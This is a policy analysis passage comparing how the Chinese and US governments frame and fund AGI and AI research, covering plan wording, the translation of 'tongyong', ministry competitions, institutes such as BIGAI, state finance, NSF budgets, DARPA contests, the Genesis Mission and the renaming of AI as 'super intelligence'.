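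China's economic goal for AI has barely changed since 2017. aisafetychina reports that Zheng Shanjie, who heads the government's main planning agency, cited a projection at a press conference during the legislature's session that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had given the same figure for related industries nine years earlier. The two figures may not cover the same industries, but ministers were still defining success in AI by economic output.

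Policy language about AGI can be useful to the people it covers even without a numerical target. A university can quote it in a grant application, and the founder of DeepSeek can say publicly that he wants to build AGI, but no official will lose a promotion if he fails. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks Beijing has acknowledged general AI as worth researching without staking the country's future on it. She notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI, and infers that the leadership regards it as a longer-term pursuit.

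A forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reads more into the clause, treating it as a declaration. The author considers AGI the most important invention in history, complains that it gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suspects that the planners did not understand what they were writing about. A simpler explanation is that they understood it well enough but did not want to commit themselves. aisafetychina calls the wording deliberately cautious, because "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in any one route.

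Costigan writes that the clause on development paths is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but another phrase in the plan sounds more ambitious. A box on frontier science includes an instruction to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a much stronger verb than "explore", and a system is something a laboratory could deliver.

The phrase comes at the end of an item on brain science, after research on how the brain works and treatments for brain diseases. The item on AI in the same box covers chips, software, model designs, algorithms, data governance and safety, and does not mention general intelligence. The planners also gave no test for when a system counts as general, so a laboratory that built a modest robot controller modelled on the brain could probably claim to have met the goal. The Human Brain Project had a similar difficulty with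 its simulated brain. Still, this line is stronger evidence that Beijing has made AGI an aim than the one about exploring.

### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* combines *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence) with *tongyong* (general, universal or in common use). Because the adjective comes before the whole phrase, the term can equally mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In English, the first suggests a machine with a mind as versatile as a person's, while the second would describe any chatbot that can both write a poem and correct a spreadsheet.

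Experts in the DigiChina forum disagree on how to translate the plan's term. Triolo writes that the plan promotes exploring "artificial general intelligence". Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and argues that it describes the range of uses a tool has, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence.

The rest of the plan gives Costigan some support. In the next sentence, the planners contrast *tongyong* large models with specialised ones for particular industries, and there the word can only mean "general-purpose". They make the same contrast between two kinds of quantum computer. A reader of the chapter would naturally give the word the same meaning each time.

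On the other hand, Chinese researchers have used 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang et al., 2024), a survey in a Chinese journal, glosses the term in English as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" and treats it as a future development, separate from existing generative AI. Officials who asked scientists for advice on AI would have encountered the term in this sense.

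The general-purpose reading also has a problem, because China already had many general-purpose models in March 2026 and the planners used an ordinary name for them in the following sentence. It would be odd to ask researchers to explore the paths to something that already existed, though the Chinese could just about mean the paths along which existing general-purpose AI should develop. On balance, the clause probably refers to something more capable than today's models, but nothing in it requires that system to meet the usual English definition of AGI.

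English translations can make the commitment sound firmer than it is. EUCLERA's version has the government "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", and "towards" suggests that general AI is the goal, which the original leaves open. The Politburo's 2023 sentence is also hard to translate. ChatGPT was then the obvious example of a system with general uses, so the phrase "attach importance to the development of" makes sense whether what follows is translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

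How *tongyong* is translated affects how ambitious the Chinese leadership appears, but neither translation specifies a capability level or a test. A ministry could still add both. The Five-Year Plan calls for a system to evaluate model capabilities, and a ministry that runs such a system could use its scores in a target. If it also set a level and a date and tied funding to the result, China would have a capability target under either translation.

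## How does the Chinese state pay for AGI research?

China's central government has no capability target for AGI, but it pays for research labelled as AGI. The money reaches laboratories through science grants, competitions, state-backed institutes, city programmes, and state-owned banks and funds. The research programmes are fairly small and divide their money among many teams, while the banks and funds announce far larger sums for the AI industry as a whole.

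Nobody has a reliable total for Chinese government spending on AI. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a US research centre that advises the White House, compared several estimates of this spending in 2018 and concluded that no credible total was possible.

### The national AI megaproject

The State Council's 2017 plan for AI came with a funding scheme called "1+N". The "1" was a new megaproject devoted entirely to AI, and the "N" stood for related projects, according to *Estrategia de financiacion en China para la inteligencia artificial* (2023), a guide from CDTI, Spain's public innovation agency.

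The megaproject funded dozens of small research projects rather than one enormous laboratory or computer, at a total cost of about $300 million, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. If there were 50 projects, each would have received an average of $6 million. The $300 million figure needs some care because ChinaTalk gives no dates for it and presents it as part of the sceptic's case in a staged debate from early 2025 about whether China is racing to build AGI.

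Older estimates of state spending on AI, which did not try to isolate AGI, differ widely depending on what is counted. The Science and Technology Policy Institute put the megaproject's 2018 spending at $131 million and judged that $82 million of it was focused on AI. It found another $32 million at the National Natural Science Foundation, which supports basic research, and $24 million in the National Key R&D Programme, for an AI total of $138 million. CSET estimated between $211 million and $452 million for the same year and channels, because it counted the whole megaproject as AI and attributed much more of the Key R&D Programme to AI.

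The $300 million figure probably covers only the megaproject's early rounds, since 2018 alone accounted for more than two-fifths of it and the programme is still awarding grants. Its first call of 2026 closed on 16 July, according to NYU Shanghai's notice for applicants, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). Each project can have up to five sub-projects and ten institutions. A project leader can apply for only one project in the round, and researchers can take part in no more than two projects across the megaproject and the key programme. These rules are sensible for sharing out grants fairly, but they would be strange in a crash programme, which would put its best people in one place.

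The megaproject may contain capability targets that outsiders can't easily see. Every proposal has to cover all the evaluation indicators in the programme guide, and applicants must log in or contact the university to read the guide. If a grant depended on an indicator such as a score on a reasoning benchmark, that indicator would meet all four parts of the test for a capability target, although it would apply to one project and not to the country.

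### The industry ministry's AGI competition

In August 2023, four months after the Politburo's sentence on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) opened a competition for "future industries". Its notice, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), lists AGI as one of four fields, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted a list of technical problems and invited companies, universities and institutes to volunteer to solve them. Provinces could normally nominate up to 15 projects in each field. MIIT would then choose up to five entrants in each category and give them up to two years to do the work. At the end, an outside body would test the results, and MIIT would name up to three winners in each category.

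The AGI list had a dozen tasks, all due by 2025. The table shows the main ones for hardware and models.

| Task | What MIIT expected by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training chip | At least 500 teraflops (trillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision; at least 128 GB of memory |
| Computing cluster | At least 1,024 accelerator cards; more than 500 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops) |
| Language model | "World advanced level" in Chinese and English; excellent results on more than 30 benchmarks with few or no examples |
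| Speech model | More than 20 languages; at least 10 kinds of speech task |
| Vision model | More than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training); strong results on more than 30 basic tasks |
| Multimodal model | A trillion parameters; at least 15 tasks without examples; quality at an "internationally advanced level" in subjective evaluation |

The requirement for 1,024 cards has become the best-known detail because ChinaTalk's sceptic calls it a rounding error next to US clusters. The figure was a minimum, but officials seem to have had a cluster of about that size in mind. If 1,024 chips each just met the ministry's chip target, together they would deliver 512 petaflops, slightly more than the ministry wanted from the whole cluster.

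The language-model task comes closer to a capability target than anything in the central plans. It measures what a system can do by its results on more than 30 benchmarks, and it includes a date and an outside test. But MIIT did not name the benchmarks or define "excellent", so the required scores are unknown. "World advanced level" is as hard to check as the 2017 plan's "world-leading".

MIIT left the exact numbers to the applicants. In the forms attached to its AGI task list, it asks each applicant to state its own performance indicators for 2025, the test conditions and the evaluation method, and to sign a promise to meet the indicators. Individual projects therefore probably have precise targets. A company that sets its own targets has good reason to promise something it can nearly do already, much as Japan's Fifth Generation planners set their final goals when they could see what they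 would finish.

On the same form, applicants report their revenue from AGI-related business in the previous financial year. No company was selling human-level AI in 2022, so the ministry must have been using the term for something already on the market. At least for this ministry, this is better evidence that the term means "general-purpose AI" than most arguments about grammar.

MIIT supplies the task list, the test and the prestige, and local governments provide much of the money. MIIT did not announce a prize, but it asked the provinces and other nominating bodies to increase their support with policy, money and resources. In November 2025, *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) launched a follow-on competition that linked nominations to local support more explicitly. Provinces could normally nominate up to 50 projects, but six provinces and cities that offered support measures,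 including Beijing and Shanghai, could nominate 20 more.

The main fields in the follow-on competition are the foundations of the AI industry, "AI + manufacturing", intelligent products and equipment, and shared technical support. AGI is no longer one of them, though developers of general models could still enter under the first field. The ministry has moved towards AI that factories can use.

### BIGAI's bet against very large language models

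The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest case of the Chinese state funding AGI in the strict sense. It opened in 2020 with backing from Beijing's municipal government and the science and education ministries, in partnership with Peking and Tsinghua universities, according to Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Its mission is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of people.

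Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's founding director, is a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, where US defence-oriented agencies had given him numerous grants. According to CSET, BIGAI has recruited some 30 top scientists with degrees from leading US and British universities, and US government programmes trained several of them.

BIGAI chose not to build very large language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. Zhu, whose slogan is "small data, big task", wants an agent that learns from limited experience, as a child does, and has to cope with a wide range of problems in a physical and social world. His researchers therefore draw on neuroscience and the study of human cognition, and place their agents in simulated environments. They also give the agents values to motivate them to explore. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas,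 Chang and Chou (2025) argue that these values are partly meant to keep what the systems learn in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

There is a good case for spending public money on this approach. Companies already pay for large language models, so a public institute adds more by trying something they neglect. A method that needs less data and computing would also be especially valuable to China, which cannot freely buy the best chips. But large language models, which BIGAI decided not to build, have improved greatly since 2020, so its approach looks less attractive than it did then.

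BIGAI's researchers have also proposed a measure of general intelligence, the Tong test. It places an agent in a virtual environment where it has to deal with objects and other agents, and grades its abilities and values on five levels. The environment can generate an unlimited number of tasks, so developers can't memorise the questions in advance, as they could with a public benchmark. A ministry that wanted to use a Tong level as a capability target would need someone other than BIGAI to run the test, because otherwise BIGAI would be grading itself.

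According to CSET, Zhu has told high-level state bodies that his AGI project is as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The comparison shows how much support he wanted. Zhu has an institute, but in early 2025 ChinaTalk found no sign that the leadership was concentrating national resources on AGI in this way.

### The Beijing Academy of AI and Wuhan

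Beijing also funded a separate institute that took the opposite approach of scaling up models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The number of parameters measures a model's size, not its ability, so Wu Dao 2.0 was more an engineering feat than evidence of general intelligence. Funding both institutes is still reasonable for a government that doesn't know which approach will work.

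Wuhan is trying a combination of the two. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". The institute leads Wuhan AI Research, a laboratory with a planned staff of 200. The laboratory helped to develop Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model that runs at a computing centre whose capacity grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024, a little less than MIIT wanted from a single cluster by 2025. China Mobile claims 1,500 petaflops for its own centre in the city.

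A second group, under Peking University, has built a "large-scale social simulator" in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society of millions of people, where officials could test policies before adopting them. Its builders expect AI agents to become more general by learning from this society. This approach is known as embodied AI because the agents act in an environment instead of only reading about one.

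Hannas and colleagues take the programme very seriously as a route to AGI and say its backers see it as a first step towards national deployment. Much of their evidence comes from the developers' own statements about the system. A simulator that monitors the movement of people through a megacity would also appeal to officials with no interest in AGI, so their support does not show that they expect AGI.

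The evidence that central research money supports the simulator is also indirect. Hannas and colleagues cite a January 2025 guide to AGI research from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs it. The passage they quote shows that a national funder wants realistic simulations with many agents, but it does not mention Wuhan.

### Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai

Local governments have used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general artificial intelligence") in programme titles more readily than the central government has. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing's measures of May 2023 as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. The city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training datasets, fund research on the algorithms behind large models, and build platforms for evaluating general AI. It also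 wanted to apply the technology to government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

Beijing's city government wrote of "exploring new paths" for general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) nearly three years before national planners used almost the same wording in the Five-Year Plan. The city's version names embodied and brain-inspired systems as paths but sets no capability level to reach. In a 2024 follow-up plan, translated by CSET, the city described its approach as "application-led" and wanted applications to drive improvements in large models.

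Anhui, an inland province, had a three-year plan for general AI that ran from 2023 to 2025. The most visible part of the plan was a national competition in the city of Wuhu in December 2023, with more than 300 project teams. Winners could get financing and publicity, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that some qualified for provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in Anhui. This condition suggests that AGI was not the province's top priority, since achieving it would not require the winners to work there.

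The competition was still running in December 2025, when Hefei, the provincial capital, hosted its "AI+Metaverse" track. The aim was to help make Hefei a centre for both technologies, according to China Daily's *Briefly* (2025).

Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is the most informative about who decides what counts as success. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) invites local organisations to work on five fields:

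- embodied intelligence, including humanoid robots and their parts;
- scientific intelligence, including drug discovery and forecasts of extreme weather;
- spatial intelligence, for understanding and generating three-dimensional worlds;
- group intelligence, for coordinating many agents or drones;
- brain-inspired intelligence, including new brain-computer interfaces.

Entrants have two years to finish. Each sets its own targets for 2027, explains why it chose them and states how to test them. Experts then assess the results. An entrant could promise a large advance in reasoning or a slightly better robotic hand, and either would count as work on "new-generation AGI" in Shanghai's sense.

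Most of Shanghai's support is practical help, such as introductions to customers and university partners. The city reserves money from its industrial development fund, with matching funds from its districts, for "especially excellent" projects. The notice sets no amount per project and no capability level that all entrants must reach.

The Jamestown Foundation sees these programmes as part of a steady movement towards AGI as a national goal. The term has indeed spread from research agendas to budgets and competitions since 2020, but it is a poor guide to what the state is funding when it can cover a weather model, a metaverse contest and a swarm of drones. A local official can show loyalty to the Politburo's 2023 statement on AGI by adding "general" to the name of a programme he was going to fund anyway. BIGAI is different because its founders built the whole institute around AGI.

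### State banks, funds and computing vouchers

Including state finance makes the totals much larger and easier to misread. Money is announced when an official or a bank chairman says it will be available, committed when there is a budget line, a signed contract or a fund with capital behind it, and spent only when a laboratory or company receives it. The table shows four prominent figures and their annual averages.

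| Source | Headline sum | Period | Average per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject, 2018 | $131 million | 1 year | $131 million | Estimated spending |
| National science and technology budget, 2025 | 1.24 trillion yuan | 1 year | 1.24 trillion yuan | Budgeted, for all of science and technology |
| Bank of China's AI programme | 1 trillion yuan | 5 years | 200 billion yuan | Announced |
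| State-backed venture fund, 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan | 20 years | About 50 billion yuan | Announced, to be raised |

The budget figure, which was about 8% higher than in 2024, comes from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. It is useful only as an upper limit on AGI funding, since the budget also pays for rockets, telescopes and cancer research.

The state-owned Bank of China announced its financing programme in January 2025. ChinaTalk gives its value in dollars as $140 billion, or $28 billion a year, and says the financing can include loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing. The programme covers chips, data and algorithms, as well as robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight designated hubs as a priority, so some of the money could help developers of frontier models.

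A loan of 1 trillion yuan is a smaller subsidy than a grant of the same size, because the borrowers must repay it. If the bank lent the full amount at an interest rate one percentage point below what companies would pay elsewhere, the borrowers would save 10 billion yuan a year while the whole sum was outstanding, or 1% of the amount lent. The actual terms will vary, and some companies may get loans that no commercial bank would offer on any terms. But state banks usually prefer borrowers who can repay, so they are unlikely to fund a speculative route to AGI.

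The venture fund announced in March 2025 has a planned total almost as large as the Bank of China's, but spread over four times as many years. The money is supposed to come from local governments and private firms, according to GZERO Media's *China announces a state backed AI fund*, so the total partly reflects what the central government hoped others would pay. Local announcements are similarly hard to use as measures of state spending on AGI. Shenzhen has a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, while TechRepublic's *Inside China’s $10B Plan to Accelerate 50+ AI and Tech Initiatives* describes a $10 billion plan in Shanghai for 50 projects in several industries, but it was unclear whether private investors were involved.

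Newer programmes often draw on money that the state has already announced. In January 2026 eight government departments published an "AI + Manufacturing" initiative, available in English as CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Eight Departments Launch “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing” Special Action* reports that the initiative will use existing funding channels and the National AI Industry Investment Fund. Adding the initiative's spending to the fund's would therefore count the same money twice.

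State funds also buy shares in companies that build models. In March 2025, several invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer whose founder talks openly about superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk, these investments were similar in scale to earlier investments in the company, which included $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek, whose breakthrough impressed the Chinese state most and did most to raise foreign estimates of Chinese AI, had no outside investors at that time. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, paid for everything.

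Computing subsidies probably reach more researchers. China Daily (2025) reports that, under a policy officials described in August 2025, the government uses bond money to issue "AI vouchers", which lower the cost of computing power for companies and laboratories. The vouchers make sense partly because China has unused computing power. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but many went into small, scattered clusters that stood partly idle. In *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, Kong and Li (2026) also warn of overcapacity, even though Chinese developers still lack secure access to the most advanced chips.

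China is trying to connect its scattered computers through a national network, the China Computing Net, which pools computing capacity across provinces. The network works well for many small jobs but is less helpful for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and long distances slow them down. A computing voucher can help a university team run an experiment it could not otherwise afford, but it can't create a cluster of 100,000 chips in one place.

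## What does US federal money for AI buy, and towards which goals?

US federal agencies fund AI mainly through research grants, government supercomputers and defence projects. Their main stated goals are to keep the country ahead in AI and to help its scientists make discoveries faster. Neither goal specifies how capable an AI system should be.

President Trump set the first goal in a January 2025 order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Dominance is a position relative to other countries, much like "world-leading" in China's 2017 plan. The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan but set no deadline for any AI capability.

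### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research in most fields of science, largely at universities. It has funded AI since the early 1960s, and its web page *Super Intelligence* puts its current AI investment at over $700 million a year. Some of the money goes to individual research groups, and some goes to the National AI Research Institutes, which are partnerships of universities that typically receive about $20 million each over five years to work on a theme such as farming or weather. NSF also runs a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and models that they could not afford themselves.

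NSF requested $655 million for AI in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). It wants to "advance next-generation AI systems" and help scientists use AI in their own fields. Any system newer than today's would qualify as "next-generation", so that standard is easy to meet.

The NSF Tech Labs programme could more easily include capability targets. It would support full-time teams working on hard engineering problems, let them run their own operations, and tie their funding to milestones. But the programme covers many technologies besides AI, and NSF's overview gives no milestones. Any AI targets would probably appear in agreements with individual teams, as they do in the Chinese industry ministry's competitions.

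### The proposed 55% cut

The $655 million was part of the White House's April request to cut NSF's budget by more than half, from $8.75 billion in 2026 to $3.96 billion in 2027. Some reports put the request at nearly $4.9 billion because they also count the $900 million requested for an Antarctic icebreaker. AI would lose much less than other fields. If the "over $700 million" on NSF's web page is comparable with the budget figure, AI's share of the agency's budget would double from about 8% to nearly 17%, even though AI funding would fall slightly.

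Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, thinks it is a mistake to protect AI in this way while cutting related sciences. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reports his view that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. There is some precedent in reinforcement learning, which NSF helped to fund in the 1980s and which borrowed heavily from psychologists' work on how animals learn. The 2027 request would abolish NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which supports such research.

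There is less evidence that the cuts have already slowed AI research. Liu quotes a researcher at the University of North Carolina whose computer science department had limited its intake of graduate researchers to three because money was short. The limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cuts can't have caused it.

Congress has so far resisted the proposal but has not passed its own budget. The table uses figures from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts.

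| NSF budget | Amount | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | $8.75 billion | |
| White House request for 2027 | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House committee's bill for 2027 | $7 billion | −20% |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | about $8.83 billion | +1% |

The Senate figure comes from a draft that the Senate Appropriations Committee released in November 2026, before formally debating the bill. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports both AI research and NSF's core research. By late November, the House had passed three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A stopgap law was keeping agencies at roughly their 2026 budgets until 11 December.

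The law firm Akin reported in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) that the White House budget office was already preparing for another stopgap funding bill, to last until 31 March. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, so they may write the final bill. A 55% cut therefore looks unlikely, though Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

These votes fit an argument that Widder (2026) made before the election in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*. He thinks that NSF's standing in the executive branch has collapsed over the past twenty years, but that the congressional spending committees never stopped defending it.

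However, the executive branch can delay money after Congress has approved it. At a hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF was holding up. He said he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The budget office has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees choose which proposals to fund, a decision that now depends largely on expert reviewers. Kratsios defended the change by saying fewer applicants were proposing groundbreaking ideas, and promised that NSF would still choose on merit. Thousands of scientists have objected. The rule would make it easier for an administration to direct research towards its own goals, such as AGI, without asking Congress to adopt them.

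### DARPA's contests

DARPA set exact targets for speech recognition in 1971 and for a self-driving vehicle in the 1980s, and it still funds AI for particular military tasks. It spends roughly $4 billion a year on all its research. In 2018 it announced a multiyear campaign worth more than $2 billion to develop AI that could adapt to new situations and explain its decisions.

DARPA has set its clearest capability targets in prize contests. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself across about 140 miles of desert fastest, with a limit of ten hours. No vehicle got as far as eight miles, so DARPA kept the money. It doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005, and a team from Stanford University won it on a 132-mile course. The race passed the four-part test for a capability target. Because DARPA could hold the race again, it also didn't have to guess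 how fast the technology would improve, which had caused a problem with its 1980s vehicle.

In a defence law passed in 2000, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The goal was to adopt a technology that did not yet work, and the armed forces missed it by a wide margin.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. In the final, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. The winning team received $4 million. Prizes went to the highest-ranked teams, with no fixed score required.

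These contests have advanced AI in ways that anyone could check, but each one tested skill at a single task, so a system that won either prize could have been useless at everything else. DARPA may have broader targets in its classified work.

### The Department of Energy's computers

The Department of Energy matters to AI because it runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers. Its Office of Science has a budget of just over $8 billion a year, but much of that pays for particle accelerators, fusion experiments and other work that has little to do with AI.

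The Department of Energy is used to setting numerical targets for hardware. It spent years working towards an "exascale" computer, one that performs a billion billion calculations per second, and its Frontier machine in Tennessee reached that speed in 2022. This was a target for an input, computing speed, which can be used to run a climate model, simulate a nuclear weapon or train an AI system.

In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia AI chips, for its Argonne laboratory near Chicago. A computer of that size in one place could train a very large model, which China's scattered clusters cannot easily do. But the department plans to share its machines among scientists in many fields, and it has not said how capable any resulting model should be. In April 2026 Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, still saw a gap in the government's AI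 supercomputing capacity.

### The Genesis Mission

Gil also leads the Genesis Mission, the government's main programme for using AI in science. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the mission is aimed at scientific discovery. A congressional commission separately proposed a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

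The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into a single platform. Scientists are to train models on the data and use AI agents to propose hypotheses, plan experiments and interpret the results. For example, a materials researcher might ask an agent for promising battery compounds, have a robotic laboratory make the best ones, and feed the measurements back into the model. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. These deadlines are easy to check, but the department could meet them with a mediocre model.

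The department's larger aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. Nobody has settled how to measure this. Laboratories could double their output of papers by having language models write them, and patent counts depend partly on how strict the patent office is. Counting new drugs or materials would be more meaningful, but many take longer than ten years to reach the market.

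Even if scientific output could be measured perfectly, the aim would not be a capability target for AI. Scientists might reach it with specialised tools that each do one thing, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A laboratory might also build AGI in 2030 without speeding up medicine much for years, because clinical trials would still need patients and time.

The first large call for proposals came in March 2026, when the department offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to work on more than 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and manufacturing. Liu reports that first-phase awards range from $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years. The full $293 million would fund 19 to 48 second-phase awards, or roughly one or two for each challenge. Awards of this size can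 pay a team to adapt existing models to a scientific problem, but can't cover the training of a new frontier model.

In July the White House announced a much larger sum, over $5 billion for 278 projects. The average is about $18 million per project, but it means little because the money is for research facilities and data sets as well as ordinary grants. Kratsios told Congress that the goal was "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world", which is another ranking with no measure for judging whether it has been achieved.

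Most of the $5 billion may not be additional money. Kovac reports that it will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal funding for science was set to fall in 2027. NSF's budget request includes Genesis work on automated experiments and very large data sets. Adding the $5 billion to the agencies' budgets would therefore count some dollars twice, as with China's "AI + Manufacturing" initiative and its existing investment fund.

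Companies have also promised help. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. Companies made further commitments in October 2026, the month the White House held a summit to launch what its *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the most ambitious science initiatives of the century. Contributions such as access to models or computing time could be very useful to scientists, but they are not federal spending. They also give companies a chance to win future customers in government laboratories.

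Gil bases his case for more spending on competition with China. At an event in April he warned of "strategic surprise", meaning that a rival might make a discovery from which the United States could not recover. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the competition depends less on a single breakthrough than on how widely each country spreads AI through its economy. The Genesis Mission arguably suits Ding's view better than Gil's. It aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI and divides its money among many fields, which makes more sense for spreading a technology than for winning a race to one discovery.

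### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in their reports, policy documents and other communications. In practice the order changed only the name, though a reader who knows the research meaning of superintelligence could easily mistake it for the most ambitious AI goal any government has adopted.

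According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, the order defines "super intelligence" (SI) as the technologies and systems that federal law already calls AI. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to serve objectives set by people. The executive branch's term therefore includes film recommendation programs and spam filters, though neither could outperform a person at anything except sorting films or email.

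Trump objected that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House justified the new name by saying it "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". But the name applies equally to the best and worst systems, so it can't show how capable any of them are.

The order leaves existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis for privacy professionals, expects organisations to have to manage two vocabularies, with "SI" in new federal documents and "AI" in statutes and contracts. This will also make budgets harder to study, because a search of federal documents for spending on superintelligence will turn up plenty, almost all of it for ordinary AI research. For example, NSF now says on its website that it has invested in "super intelligence research since the early 1960s", but the work from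 that time included programs that played draughts and proved simple theorems.

The order could still lead to a change in the law. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI and assess whether it should modify or replace the legal definition of AI. By early December there was no public sign that he had delivered the proposal, although he could have submitted it privately, so it is unknown whether the definition names a level of capability.

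If a legal definition of AGI specifies a level of capability, Congress could use that level as a threshold, but it would become a target only if an agency also had money and a date for reaching it. A demanding definition, such as AI that outperforms human experts in most fields, might even reduce funding. If Congress replaced "AI" with "AGI" in the law authorising a research programme, the programme would no longer cover most AI.

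Congress may not be interested anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have little reason to write one of Trump's favourite phrases into law. On the day the proposal was due, Trump was still trying to get a television presenter to use the term. He wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

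### The "Super Intelligence Force"

Five days after the renaming order, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said its purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force's mandate also covers threats from AI, and its report is due around 1 February 2027.

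The goal implies that the United States is already first, so the task force could succeed by keeping things as they are. Trump did not say whether leading means having the most capable model, the most computing power or the most users, and each would suggest a different policy. The government might concentrate its money on one laboratory to get the best model, or spend it on training people and making electricity cheaper to gain users.

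The task force's membership suggests that its concerns go beyond research. Its members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). They will report to Trump and his chief of staff, and consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. The February report could recommend a capability target, but this group seems more likely to concentrate on security, competition and the government's own use of AI.

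### State computing programmes

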